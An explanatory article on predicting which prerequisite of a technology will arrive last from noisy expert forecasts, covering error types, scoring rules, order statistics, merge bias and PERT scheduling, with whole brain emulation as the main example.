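# Predicting technology bottlenecks from noisy forecasts, and the reliability of expert timelines

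## What is a bottleneck in a technology timeline, and what makes a forecast noisy?

Technology forecasting means estimating when a technology that does not yet exist will begin to work. Most ambitious technologies depend on several separate advances, often in unrelated fields, and work only once the last necessary advance is in place. Whether rough forecasts of these advances can show which one will come last depends heavily on how accurate experts have been when dating speculative technologies. The last advance is easy to identify if experts typically miss by three years and it arrives twenty years after the others, but identifying it is close to guesswork if those numbers are reversed.

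A *prerequisite* is a capability that must exist before the target technology can work. The *bottleneck* is the prerequisite that arrives last, and so determines when the target technology can work. Prerequisites have prerequisites of their own, and together with the dependencies between them they form the *technology network*. In *Will We Hit a Wall?*, Alstott (2014) applied this idea to whole brain emulation, the proposed reproduction of a brain's function in a computer. Alstott argued that most forecasts of emulation consider only a fraction of its network, and claimed that even noisy forecasts can reveal the bottleneck. Alstott uses "bottleneck" to mean a slowly developing technology, which differs slightly from the definition above because a slow technology begun decades ago can arrive before a faster one that nobody has started.

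### From the dates of the parts to the date of the whole

Take an invented case. An electric airliner needs a light motor, a cooling system and a battery that stores enough energy, and these will arrive in 2035, 2042 and 2050. The airliner can fly in 2050, because its date is the maximum of the three:

$$T = \max(T_{\text{motor}}, T_{\text{cooling}}, T_{\text{battery}})$$

A crash programme that delivers the motor in 2030 would not bring the airliner forward from 2050, because the battery is not due until then. If the battery arrived five years earlier, the airliner would too. But if the battery arrived fifteen years earlier, in 2035, the airliner would arrive only eight years earlier, because the cooling system, still due in 2042, would become the bottleneck.

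Engineers may also have more than one way to build the thing. Suppose a hydrogen fuel cell could replace the battery and will arrive in 2046. The battery route is complete in 2050 and the fuel-cell route in 2046, so the airliner now flies in 2046. The rule is to take the maximum within each route $r$ and then the minimum across routes:

$$T = \min_{r} \; \max_{i \in r} \; T_i$$

Even a miraculous power source that arrived tomorrow could not bring the airliner forward past 2042, because both routes need the cooling system.

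Gwern Branwen's essay *Technology Forecasting* (2014) uses this minimum to criticize pessimists. A technology fails only if every route to it fails, but pessimists list its steps, find one that looks hopeless and conclude that the whole technology will fail. A critic of the Wright brothers could have shown correctly that their methods would never reproduce the flight of a bird, without learning anything about whether people would fly. Branwen concedes that sometimes every known way of doing a step is hard, and gives the example of a scheme for selecting human embryos over many generations in the laboratory. The scheme depends on turning stem cells into eggs or sperm and back again, for which there is probably only one effective procedure. That makes this step a serious candidate for the bottleneck, which a step with six possible substitutes usually is not.

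### Whole brain emulation and its parts

Whole brain emulation (WBE) is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce its function. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of an Oxford workshop, splits the task into three capabilities. Researchers must scan a brain finely enough to capture the structure that matters. They must turn the scan into a software model by tracing neurons through the images, finding the synapses that connect them and estimating how each synapse behaves. And they need computers with enough memory and speed to run the model. The word "emulation" implies that the model works internally as the brain does, as well as giving similar outputs. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could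 imitate the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would most likely invent an answer, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. Nobody has emulated a human brain. Complete connectomes (maps of a nervous system's neurons and their connections) exist for small animals such as a roundworm and the fruit fly, but the largest human sample at that resolution is about one cubic millimetre.

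Under their three headings, Sandberg and Bostrom list twenty narrower capabilities in a table, from the chemical fixing of tissue to the simulation of a body. The table is a technology network, or at least the top of one. They also wrote that the interlinked nature of the field "avoids any obvious technology thresholds and bottlenecks", but this conflicts with the table mostly in wording. They meant that work on one capability seldom has to wait for another to be complete. For example, microscopes and image processing improve side by side. A finished emulation still needs all twenty capabilities. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, made this explicit by setting the earliest date of emulation at the latest of the arrival dates for hardware, scanning and neuroscience.

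Emulation also has alternative routes. The roadmap mentions using purpose-built chips instead of general computers, and placing measuring devices inside a living brain instead of slicing up a preserved one. Both would still need a good model of how neurons behave, so a delay in neuroscience would delay them too.

### Three faults in a set of forecasts

A *noisy forecast* carries some information about the true date, mixed with error. The error has two components, and it helps to write them out. If $T_i$ is the true date of prerequisite $i$ and $F_i$ is the forecast, then

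$$F_i = T_i + s + e_i$$

Here $s$ is *shared error*, such as general optimism about technology, which moves the forecasts of all prerequisites in the same direction. The term $e_i$ is *separate error*, which affects one prerequisite's forecast independently of the others. For example, a forecaster might understand motors well but batteries badly. The invented airliner, without the fuel cell, shows how the effects of the two errors differ.

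| | Motor | Cooling system | Battery | Airliner | Apparent bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True dates | 2035 | 2042 | 2050 | 2050 | Battery |
| Shared error: all five years early | 2030 | 2037 | 2045 | 2045 | Battery |
| Separate error: cooling two years late, battery ten years early | 2035 | 2044 | 2040 | 2044 | Cooling system |

Shared error makes the predicted date wrong but doesn't change the order of the prerequisites, because $s$ cancels when one forecast is subtracted from another. Separate errors can reverse the order of two prerequisites, but only when the errors differ by more than the true gap between the prerequisites, which is eight years for the cooling system and the battery.

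Real optimism probably doesn't shift every date by the same $s$. A forecaster in 2026 who halved every waiting time would put the cooling system in 2034 and the battery in 2038. The order stays the same, but the gap shrinks from eight years to four, so a smaller separate error is enough to reverse the order.

The size of the separate error also varies between prerequisites. Sandberg and Bostrom expected computing to be the easiest part of emulation to extrapolate, since a mass market pays for it and long trends exist. They expected the most difficulty in forecasting tasks that hardly anyone outside brain emulation needs, such as identifying cell types automatically, because these have few researchers and weak funding. Sandberg made a similar judgement in his 2014 model, where the time needed for scanning has a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10 years and the time needed for neuroscience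 has one of 30. He admits that these figures are guesses, but neuroscience does seem harder to forecast, because scanning is an engineering problem and nobody yet knows what kind of problem interpreting a scan will be.

The last fault is a prerequisite missing from the list. Suppose the airliner also needs a new power supply at airports, which will arrive in 2055, and no forecaster thought of it. Even if every forecast on the list were exact, the predicted date for the airliner would be five years too early and the predicted bottleneck would be wrong. Further work on the motor, cooling and battery forecasts would not help.

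Lists of bottlenecks change. The 2008 table has a row for reading functional properties from scanned tissue, though how far that would be possible was named as a main uncertainty. It has no row for recording the activity of living brains, so a forecaster who dated only its rows would have given no date for that capability. Zanichelli and colleagues make recording brain function one of three core capabilities, along with mapping structure and running the emulation.

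### How to state a date and how to score it

A single year leaves out most of what a forecaster believes. Three common ways to state a forecast more fully are a median, an interval, and a probability by a fixed year. Sandberg's model, run over 100,000 random scenarios, gives a median of 2064, meaning a 50% chance of arrival by then. A quarter of the probability falls before 2053 and a quarter after 2080, so the middle half covers 27 years. The chance of arrival before 2040 is 2.4%.

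The median comes with a condition that readers easily lose, namely that emulation arrives at all. In a fifth of the model's scenarios it never does, because computers stop improving too soon. Counting those scenarios, the chance of emulation before 2064 is 40% rather than 50%. (Sandberg warns against taking the one-fifth figure seriously as an estimate.)

Once the event has happened, the simplest score is the error in years, which is the forecast date minus the true date. The average signed error shows whether forecasts lean early or late, and the average absolute error shows how far off they typically were. Two forecasts that miss by ten years in opposite directions have an average signed error of zero but an average absolute error of ten years, so it matters which average a study reports.

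Probabilities need a different test, *calibration*, which is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of the events a forecaster gives a 70% chance, about 70% should occur, and about half of all true dates should fall inside that forecaster's 50% intervals. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, checked 85 forecasts of rain this way. When the stated chance was 80% or more, it rained about half the time. Good calibration alone is of little use, because a forecaster who gives the local average chance of rain every day is well calibrated but cannot tell a wet day from a dry one.

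Brier therefore proposed a score that measures both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart. In its usual modern form, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1, the worst possible. (Brier added the squares for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles the score.) Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that the airliner's motor arrives by 2035. If it does, the score is $(0.7-1)^2 = 0.09$; if it does not, $(0.7-0)^2 = 0.49$. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating their real belief. If that belief is 70%, stating it gives an expected score of 0.21, while claiming 95% to look decisive gives about 0.27.

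Statisticians call a score *proper* when, as here, no forecaster can expect to do better by stating something other than an honest belief. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, show what goes wrong otherwise. They simulated 10,000 products that fail at random times and several forecasters of the failure dates. One had the correct probabilities; another had the same information but gave dates that were too early, with too little spread. A plausible-looking score that is not proper ranked the second forecaster first. A proper one, the continuous ranked probability score, put the correct forecaster ahead, at 0.495 against 0.576 (lower is better). This score extends Brier's idea to a whole timeline. It takes the squared gap between the forecast probability $F(s)$ that the event has happened by time $s$ and the fact of whether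 it has, and adds these up over all times:

$$\text{CRPS}(F,t) = \int \left(F(s) - \mathbb{1}\{s \ge t\}\right)^2 ds$$

The term $\mathbb{1}\{s \ge t\}$ is 0 before the true date $t$ and 1 from then on. If a forecaster names a single year with complete certainty, the score is the size of the error in years.

### Forecasts of things that have not happened

All of this assumes a known true date, which brain emulation does not have. In October 2026 an observer knows only that the date is later. Statisticians call this *right-censoring*, and it also occurs in medical trials that end while some patients are still alive. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) handles it by cutting off the forecast at the same point as the observation. All the probability that a forecaster placed after 2026 is added together as one outcome, "not yet",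 and the score compares the resulting forecast with what happened. Two forecasts that agree up to 2026 therefore get identical scores, however much they differ afterwards.

If three forecasters gave median dates for emulation of 2020, 2030 and 2064, the 2020 forecast is already at least six years too early, and its error can only grow. The other two have no error yet, so neither can be shown to be more accurate. Taggart and colleagues prove that medians and intervals of this kind can still receive a sound partial score. Forecasts of the *mean* date can't, because the mean depends on how the probability is spread over the distant future, and a forecaster can shift it by decades without changing anything before the cut-off.

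The partial evidence is also lopsided. Until an event happens, only forecasts that were too early can be proved wrong. A tally of failed predictions for an unrealised technology will therefore consist entirely of over-optimistic ones, even if the forecasters as a group lean towards pessimism. A forecast conditional on arrival, like Sandberg's median, can never be refuted if emulation never arrives, because its condition is never met. Emulation is also a single event, so a hundred forecasts of it share one outcome, which is too few to test anybody's calibration. Most of the track record therefore has to come from other technologies.

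Forecasts of a technology's prerequisites can be scored sooner than forecasts of the technology itself, because a prerequisite can arrive decades earlier. For example, a forecast made in 2008 of when the first complete connectome of an adult fruit fly would arrive can now be fully scored. But prerequisites that arrive early are, by definition, not the bottleneck, so the forecasts that can be scored first matter least to the final date.

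## Can noisy forecasts still show which prerequisite will come last?

Alstott published his claim in *Brain Emulation and Connectomics* (2013), a special issue of the Journal of Artificial General Intelligence that appeared in April 2014. He gave two reasons for looking for bottlenecks early. A forecast of brain emulation must account for them to be accurate, and researchers who know where they are can immediately start work on the technologies that affect the date, rather than on ones that would have been ready in time anyway.

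He also argued that a bottleneck may not be obvious. Even an easy prerequisite can be the bottleneck if it has to wait for something else. Suppose a new microscope would take five years to build, but nobody can design it until a certain dye exists, and the dye arrives in 2045. The microscope then arrives in 2050, later than a much harder project that began in 2020 and took 25 years. The bottleneck also doesn't have to be whatever holds researchers up today. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), the main barrier to better brain models is experimental data, not hardware or algorithms. That could be true now even if the data arrive in 2040 and another prerequisite arrives in 2060.

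Finding the bottleneck requires a detailed description of the network and a forecast for each part of it. The forecasts will be bad, but Alstott claims they may still be good enough. How bad they can be before this claim fails is a probability question that we can mostly answer with a few lines of algebra.

### Two prerequisites

Suppose a forecaster expects prerequisite 1 in year $\mu_1$, and the true date follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) around that year with standard deviation $\sigma_1$. Prerequisite 2 has its own $\mu_2$ and $\sigma_2$, and the two errors are independent. The difference between the true dates is then also normal. Its mean is $\mu_1-\mu_2$, and its variance, the square of its standard deviation, is the sum of the two variances. Prerequisite 1 comes last whenever this difference is above zero, which happens with probability

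$$P(\text{1 comes last}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below $x$. If the forecasts are 20 years apart and each has a standard deviation of 10 years, the fraction is $20/14.1 = 1.41$, and the prerequisite with the later forecast has a 92% chance of arriving later. The table gives this chance for other gaps and amounts of noise.

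| Gap between the forecasts | σ = 10 years each | σ = 20 years each | σ = 30 years each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 64% | 57% | 55% |
| 10 years | 76% | 64% | 59% |
| 20 years | 92% | 76% | 68% |
| 40 years | over 99% | 92% | 83% |

The chance of ordering two prerequisites correctly depends only on the ratio of the gap to the noise, so the same percentages recur along the diagonals. To be 90% sure of the order, a forecaster needs a gap of about 1.8 times the standard deviation, which is 18 years when the standard deviation is 10 years and 54 years when it is 30.

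The right-hand column is probably the most favourable to Alstott. A standard deviation of 30 years makes a forecast close to useless for predicting a date, since about a third of the true dates would fall more than 30 years away from it. Yet two such forecasts 20 years apart give odds of about two to one that the prerequisites will arrive in the forecast order. That is weak evidence, but it would help a funder choose between two projects.

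Errors in technology forecasts may well grow in proportion to the wait, so that a forecaster who is off by 3 years on a 10-year wait is off by 15 years on a 50-year wait. If so, a gap of a given number of years is weaker evidence of which prerequisite will come last when both forecasts are distant. The formula still works if logarithms replace the waiting times, because the longer wait also has the larger logarithm. Suppose one standard deviation of error means being wrong by a factor of two. Forecast waits of 10 and 30 years are then in the right order 87% of the time, while waits of 30 and 50 years, also 20 years apart, are in the right order only 70% of the time.

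The formula can overstate the chance that the order is right when it is applied to raw forecasts. It assumes that $\mu$ is the best estimate given everything known, including how late prerequisites of this sort usually are. A raw forecast is the true date plus an error, so when two raw forecasts are far apart, part of the gap is usually error. Suppose the true dates and the forecast errors each have a standard deviation of 20 years. If two forecasts are 20 years apart, the best estimate of the true gap is only 10 years, and the chance that the order is right is 69%, not the 76% in the table.

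### The average over many pairs

The table answers the question for a given gap. To judge a whole set of forecasts, it is more useful to know how often they put two prerequisites in the right order when somebody picks the pair at random. This depends on the correlation $\rho$ between forecast dates and true dates, which is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for worthless ones. If forecast and truth are jointly normal, then

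$$P(\text{right order}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

The formula has a neat geometrical explanation. For each pair, let $D$ be the true difference between the dates and $G$ the forecast difference, each divided by its standard deviation. The correlation between $D$ and $G$ is again $\rho$, so

$$G = \rho D + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\, Z$$

where $Z$ is noise that has nothing to do with $D$. Now plot every pair as a point, with $D$ on the horizontal axis and $Z$ on the vertical one. The points form a round cloud, equally dense in all directions. The forecasts get the order wrong when $D$ and $G$ have opposite signs, and the points where this happens fill two opposite wedges of the cloud, each with an angle of $\arccos \rho$. Together the wedges take up a share $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$ of the full circle. Subtracting that share from 1 gives the formula.

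If the forecast errors are unrelated to the true dates and have a standard deviation $k$ times that of the true dates, then $\rho = 1/\sqrt{1+k^2}$. Forecasts then put 85% of pairs in the right order when $k = 0.5$, 75% when $k = 1$, and 65% when $k = 2$, compared with 50% for guessing. The best general argument for Alstott's claim is that accuracy falls slowly as noise rises, so even forecasts with far more error than information can do better than chance.

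Nobody knows $\rho$ for the prerequisites of brain emulation, because most of the true dates lie in the future, but the spread of the forecasts and the usual size of past errors on comparable technologies give a rough estimate. Suppose a list of forecasts has a standard deviation of 25 years, and separate errors on similar technologies have had a standard deviation of 20 years. Variances add, so the true dates should have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{25^2-20^2} = 15$ years. Then $\rho$ is $15/25 = 0.6$, and about 70% of pairs should be in the right order. If past errors were as large as the spread of the forecasts, the estimate of $\rho$ would be zero, because the forecasts would look the same as noisy forecasts of prerequisites that all arrive at the same time.

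### Picking one from ten

A complex technology has more than two prerequisites, and the forecaster has to identify which will come last. This is harder than ordering a pair, because the true bottleneck must be forecast to arrive after every other prerequisite, and an error in the forecast for any one of the others could put that one last instead.

Statisticians call the values of a sample, sorted from smallest to largest, its *order statistics*. The largest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. This figure grows slowly with sample size, from 0.56 for two draws to 1.87 for twenty and 2.51 for a hundred. So if ten prerequisites have true dates with a standard deviation of 15 years, the last arrives on average 23 years after the mean date.

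A forecaster can't see the true dates, so they pick the prerequisite with the latest forecast. Whether the pick is right depends on that prerequisite's true date. Statisticians call this date a *concomitant*, meaning the value of one variable that accompanies a value selected on another. In *Distribution and Expected Value of the Rank of a Concomitant*, David, O'Connell and Yang (1977) studied where the concomitant ranks among the other values of its own variable, which here means how late the chosen prerequisite really is compared with the others. They found that formulas derived for very large samples need only small corrections even when the sample is modest, so the theory can be used for a list of ten prerequisites.

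When forecasts and true dates are both measured in standard deviations from their means, each true date equals $\rho$ times its forecast, plus a remainder unrelated to the forecast. The latest of ten forecasts averages 1.54, while the remainder still averages zero, so the chosen prerequisite arrives on average $\rho \times 1.54$ standard deviations after the mean. The table shows the resulting values, along with how often the choice is right. The percentages have no simple formula, so they were calculated by numerical integration over the joint distribution and could be off by about a percentage point.

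| Noise compared with the true spread | ρ | Average true date of the prerequisite forecast to be last | Chance that it really is last | Chance that the real last one is among the three latest forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 0.89 | 1.38 standard deviations after the mean | 64% | 93% |
| Equal | 0.71 | 1.09 | 43% | 78% |
| Twice as large | 0.45 | 0.69 | 26% | 58% |
| Forecasts carry no information | 0 | 0 | 10% | 30% |

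When the noise in forecasts is as large as the true spread of dates, forecasts put three in four pairs of prerequisites in the right order, but the prerequisite predicted to come last is usually not the one that does. The prediction is rarely far wrong, though, and the predicted bottleneck is on average between second and third from the end. If the true dates have a standard deviation of 15 years, it arrives about 16 years after the mean date, compared with 23 years for the real bottleneck.

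A shortlist of the three prerequisites forecast to arrive last is much more likely to include the real bottleneck than a single pick. Work on the runner-up can still be useful, because it becomes the new bottleneck if somebody speeds up the first one by enough, as with the cooling system in the airliner example. Alstott's advice to direct effort towards the bottleneck therefore works even with fairly noisy forecasts if the effort is spread across the few latest candidates, but putting everything into one requires much better forecasts.

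Longer lists make the single choice worse. For normally distributed dates with any correlation short of 1, the chance of naming the last prerequisite falls towards zero as the list grows, because a long list contains many late candidates close together and somewhere among them is a large error. The loss in years grows much more slowly. On a list of twenty, the length of the table in the 2008 roadmap for brain emulation, and with noise equal to the true spread, the chosen prerequisite would arrive on average 1.32 standard deviations after the mean and the real last one 1.87. This gap is only slightly wider than on a list of ten. (The twenty rows of the roadmap are not independent draws, so this is only an indication.)

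Noisy forecasts are a good deal more reliable for identifying the last prerequisite than for predicting when it will arrive. The latest forecast is likely to be too late, because a large error in that direction is one way a forecast becomes the latest. In the same example of ten prerequisites with equal noise, the latest forecast is on average 33 years after the mean, while the true date for that prerequisite is on average only 16 years after it.

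### Errors that every forecast shares

So far $\sigma$ has stood only for separate error. Shared error doesn't change the order of the forecasts, as the airliner example showed, and this is true for a list of any length. A forecaster whose dates are all 15 years too late will be badly wrong about the date of brain emulation but can still be right about what will delay it.

This changes how to read the earlier numbers. Suppose that forecasts of two prerequisites each have a total error with a standard deviation of 25 years, of which the shared part contributes 20 and the separate part 15 ($20^2+15^2=25^2$). The forecasts are 20 years apart. Somebody who put 25 into the formula would conclude that the order is right with a probability of 71%. The correct figure uses 15 and is 83%. (True dates can move together as well, for example when one discovery speeds up several fields, and this also makes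 the order surer than two independent spreads would suggest.)

A poor record on dates therefore doesn't refute Alstott by itself. If experts have typically missed by 25 years, they may have been too optimistic about every technology by a similar amount, in which case their rankings may be excellent, or they may have made unrelated mistakes, in which case their rankings are poor. Researchers can distinguish the two by comparing the same people's errors on several technologies forecast at the same time, since any shared optimism is what those errors have in common. Studies that report only an average error in years don't allow this comparison.

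Whether an error is shared also depends on which prerequisites are compared. Suppose forecasters all expect a large public programme for brain research, and it never comes. Their forecasts for scanning and neuroscience would both be too early, perhaps by similar amounts, which would leave the order of those two unchanged. The mistake would hardly affect their forecast for computing, because the money for computers comes from elsewhere. Computing would therefore look later than it should relative to the other two, and forecasters could wrongly conclude that it will come last.

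### When the claim fails

Forecasts that lie close together are almost no help in working out which prerequisite will come last. The order still matters, because the true dates can be far apart. If two forecasts name the same year, and each has a standard deviation of 20 years, the true dates are on average 23 years apart. One prerequisite will probably arrive decades after the other, and there is no way to tell which from the forecasts. A list on which everything is due "around 2050" is therefore no evidence that the prerequisites will arrive together. The forecasters may have had little to go on and given the same vague answer each time.

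Errors that run in opposite directions do more damage, because polling more experts doesn't remove them. Suppose that interpreting brain scans will arrive 20 years after the scanners, and that individual forecasts of either have random errors with a standard deviation of 30 years. One forecaster gets the order right 68% of the time. Averaging 25 independent forecasters cuts the random error to 6 years, and the panel gets the order right 99% of the time. Now suppose that forecasters also tend to put interpretation 12 years too early and scanners 12 years too late, so that on average they have interpretation arriving 4 years before the scanners. A single forecaster is still right 46% of the time, because the random error is much larger than that 4-year gap. The panel of 25 is right only 32% of the time, and a larger panel would do worse. Agreement among many experts suggests that random error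 is small, but they may still share a mistaken belief about one field that they don't hold about the other.

If forecasters are too optimistic about every prerequisite by the same amount, their forecasts can still show which one will come last. Uneven optimism can change the order. For brain emulation, the dangerous case would be forecasters being most optimistic about the prerequisite they understand least, because this would hide the step most likely to come last.

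The remaining problem is that one forecast may be much more uncertain than the other. The formula for two prerequisites adds their variances, so the larger one dominates. With Sandberg's standard deviations of 10 years for scanning and 30 for neuroscience, and forecasts 20 years apart, the prerequisite with the later forecast has a 74% chance of coming last. Knowing exactly when scanning will arrive would raise this only to 75%, while cutting the standard deviation for neuroscience to 10 years would raise it to 92%. A forecaster with limited time should therefore work on the more uncertain forecast, even though the other is much easier to improve.

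When there are only two prerequisites, the one with the later forecast is always more likely to come last. With more than two, the one with the earliest forecast can be the most likely to come last if its date is uncertain enough. Suppose nine prerequisites are forecast for 2050, each with a standard deviation of 5 years, and a tenth is forecast for 2045 with a standard deviation of 30. The last of the nine will probably arrive within a few years of 2057, and there is a 34% chance that the tenth arrives after all nine. Each of the others has only about a 7% chance of being last, so the tenth is nearly five times as likely as any other to be the bottleneck. A forecaster who recorded only the dates, without the spreads, would have ruled it out.

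## How does the slowest of several steps set the overall date?

When a technology needs several prerequisites with uncertain dates, the last one arrives, on average, later than the latest single forecast. Dating the technology by that forecast is an error called *merge bias*. Suppose three independent prerequisites each have a median date of 2050 and a standard deviation of 10 years. The latest forecast is then 2050, but each prerequisite has only a 50% chance of arriving by that date, so the chance that all three are ready is $0.5^3$, or 12.5%. The last of them arrives on average in about 2058.5.

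Ballesteros-Pérez (2017) uses dice to explain merge bias in *M-PERT. A manual project duration estimation technique for teaching scheduling basics*. One die averages 3.5, the higher of two averages about 4.5, and the highest of ten averages about 5.8, though every die is fair. Merge bias likewise appears even when each separate forecast is unbiased, because a prerequisite that arrives early cannot make up for another that arrives late.

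For $n$ independent prerequisites with the same expected date $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected date of the last one follows from an integral in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022):

$$E[\max] = \mu + \sigma \, n \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\varphi(x)\,dx$$

Here $\varphi(x)$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $x$, and $\Phi(x)$ is again the area under the curve to the left of $x$. Any of the $n$ prerequisites could be the last to arrive, at $x$, and the probability that the other $n-1$ have all arrived before then is $\Phi(x)^{n-1}$.

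| Prerequisites, each forecast for 2050 with σ = 10 years | Chance that all are ready by 2050 | Added to the common date | Expected date of the last | Standard deviation of that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 0.56σ | 2055.6 | 8.3 years |
| 3 | 12.5% | 0.85σ | 2058.5 | 7.5 years |
| 5 | 3% | 1.16σ | 2061.6 | 6.7 years |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.54σ | 2065.4 | 5.9 years |

The addition grows in proportion to the uncertainty. With a standard deviation of 30 years instead of 10, ten prerequisites would add 46 years.

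The merge correction applies to best estimates, not raw forecasts. In the earlier example of ten prerequisites with equally large forecast errors, the latest raw forecast was already, on average, ten years later than the date the last prerequisite actually arrived, so adding the correction would increase the error.

### Clark's formula for two dates

Prerequisites seldom have identical forecasts. Clark (1961), in *The Greatest of a Finite Set of Random Variables*, gave the expected maximum of two normal variables with any means, any spreads and any correlation between them. For two arrival dates $T_1$ and $T_2$ it is

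$$E[\max(T_1,T_2)] = \mu_1\,\Phi(\alpha) + \mu_2\,\Phi(-\alpha) + a\,\varphi(\alpha)$$

$$a = \sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\rho_{12}\,\sigma_1\sigma_2} \qquad\qquad \alpha = \frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{a}$$

The expected dates of the two prerequisites are $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, their standard deviations are $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, and $\rho_{12}$ is the correlation between the two arrival dates. The standard deviation of the difference between the dates is $a$, and $\alpha$ is the gap between the forecasts divided by $a$. The first prerequisite comes last with probability $\Phi(\alpha)$, so the first two terms average the two forecasts, weighting each by the chance that its prerequisite comes last. The third term is needed because a prerequisite is more likely to come last when it runs late.

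Suppose two steps are forecast for 2060 and 2040, each with a standard deviation of 20 years, and their dates are independent. Then $a$ is 28.3 and $\alpha$ is 0.71, which gives $\Phi(\alpha)=0.76$ and $\varphi(\alpha)=0.311$. The first two terms sum to 2055.2 and the third is 8.8, so the expected date is 2064, four years after the later forecast. If both forecasts were 2060, the expected date would be 11 years after them. Merge bias is largest when the forecasts are close together and almost disappears when one is far later than the rest.

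With more than two prerequisites, Clark's method is approximate. The forecaster finds the mean and variance of the later of two dates, treats that date as normally distributed, combines it with the third, and so on down the list. For the three prerequisites due in 2050, the result is within a week of the exact answer. *Propagating Elevation-Map Uncertainty Through the Contact Maximum in Closed Form* (Kučera and Zimmermann, 2026) applies the same repeated pairing to a rover whose wheels rest on the highest of several uncertain patches of ground. Compared with heavy simulation on 317 stretches of terrain, the median error in average path cost was 0.19%. A method that used only the patch expected to be highest was off by 2.3%.

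### PERT and the single critical path

Project planners made the equivalent mistake on a large scale in the late 1950s. In January 1958, the US Navy began work on a method, later known as the Program Evaluation and Review Technique (PERT), for scheduling Polaris, its submarine-launched missile. According to the Navy Special Projects Office's *Program Evaluation Research Task, Summary Report, Phase 1* (1958), the programme might have more than 5,000 events to track, and engineers said the only realistic way to estimate how long research would take was to give a range of times.

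Engineers gave three durations for each step: optimistic ($O$), most likely ($L$) and pessimistic ($P$). Planners used these to calculate a mean of $(O+4L+P)/6$ and a standard deviation of $(P-O)/6$. They then set each step's duration to its mean and looked for the longest chain of dependent steps, the *critical path*. They took the length of this chain as the project's expected duration and the sum of its steps' variances as the measure of uncertainty, ignoring all other chains.

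PERT's creators, including Clark, knew that this made predicted completion dates too early. Ballesteros-Pérez quotes the 1959 paper that introduced the method, in which they admitted that its expected times "are always too small". MacCrimmon and Ryavec (1964) set out to measure the errors in *An Analytical Study of the PERT Assumptions*. According to Ballesteros-Pérez, they found that PERT gives too early a date and too wide a spread unless one path is clearly longer than every other.

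The size of the bias varies widely. In *Monte Carlo Methods and the PERT Problem*, Van Slyke (1963) tested a sample network from an Air Force handbook. PERT gave an expected duration of 66 time units, and simulation gave 67. When he changed the distributions so that extreme durations were as likely as middling ones, PERT gave 72 and simulation about 77.6. He thought PERT was probably accurate enough for a large fraction of real networks. But *Bias in Pert Project Completion Time Calculations for a Real Network* describes a project whose manager seemed very likely to finish on time when the chances were actually very poor. The bias is worst when several parallel paths have similar means and large variances. Forecasts for a speculative technology can easily meet both conditions, for example when every prerequisite is expected "around 2050", give or take decades.

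### Simulating a five-step network

Van Slyke's remedy was *Monte Carlo* simulation, which draws random durations many times and records the results. (Sandberg used the same technique to estimate the date of brain emulation.) Van Slyke also objected to the idea of a single critical path, since any of several paths may turn out to be the longest. He proposed a *criticality index* for each step, the probability that the step lies on the path that determines the finishing date. Simulation provides an estimate of this probability, which PERT could not.

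The invented project below has five steps. A laboratory needs a new stain for brain tissue, and both a microscope and tracing software depend on the stain. Work on a model of how neurons behave can proceed separately. Assembly starts when the microscope, the software and the neuron model are all ready. The durations are independent and normally distributed, except that assembly always takes three years.

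| Step | Must wait for | Mean duration | Standard deviation | On PERT's critical path? | Criticality index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stain | nothing | 10 years | 4 years | No | 58% |
| Microscope | stain | 10 years | 4 years | No | 29% |
| Software | stain | 10 years | 4 years | No | 29% |
| Neuron model | nothing | 21 years | 3 years | Yes | 42% |
| Assembly | microscope, software, neuron model | 3 years | 0 | Yes | 100% |

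In each run, the computer draws one duration for every step. Suppose the first draw gives 12 years for the stain, 9 for the microscope, 13 for the software and 19 for the neuron model. The microscope is ready in year 21, the software in year 25 and the neuron model in year 19. Assembly starts in year 25 and ends in year 28, and the computer adds one to the tallies for the stain, the software and assembly. In the second run, the draws are 8, 11, 7 and 22 years. The neuron model is ready last, the project ends in year 25, and the computer adds one to the tallies for the neuron model and assembly. After many runs, a step's tally divided by the number of runs estimates its criticality index. Van Slyke calculated that about 10,000 runs bring the estimate within one percentage point of the true value 95% of the time.

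The indices in the table come from direct calculation, and a long simulation would give nearly the same values. The average duration is 27.1 years. PERT gives 24, because the neuron model takes 21 years on average and the two chains through the stain take 20. PERT would also put the chance of finishing within 24 years at 50%, but the real chance is about 20%.

PERT also identifies the wrong step. The neuron model is on its critical path and the stain is not, but the stain is more likely to determine the date because two chains depend on it and either can run late. The effect is much stronger in an example Van Slyke built, where a step off PERT's critical path had an index of 0.72 and the steps on it had 0.27.

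### Dates that move together

So far we have assumed that the dates are independent, but prerequisites often share a funder, a workforce or an earlier step. In the example with forecasts of 2060 and 2040, each with a standard deviation of 20 years, the prerequisite forecast for 2060 comes last 76% of the time if the dates are independent. If their correlation is 0.8, it comes last 94% of the time, because the standard deviation of the difference between the dates falls from 28 years to 13.

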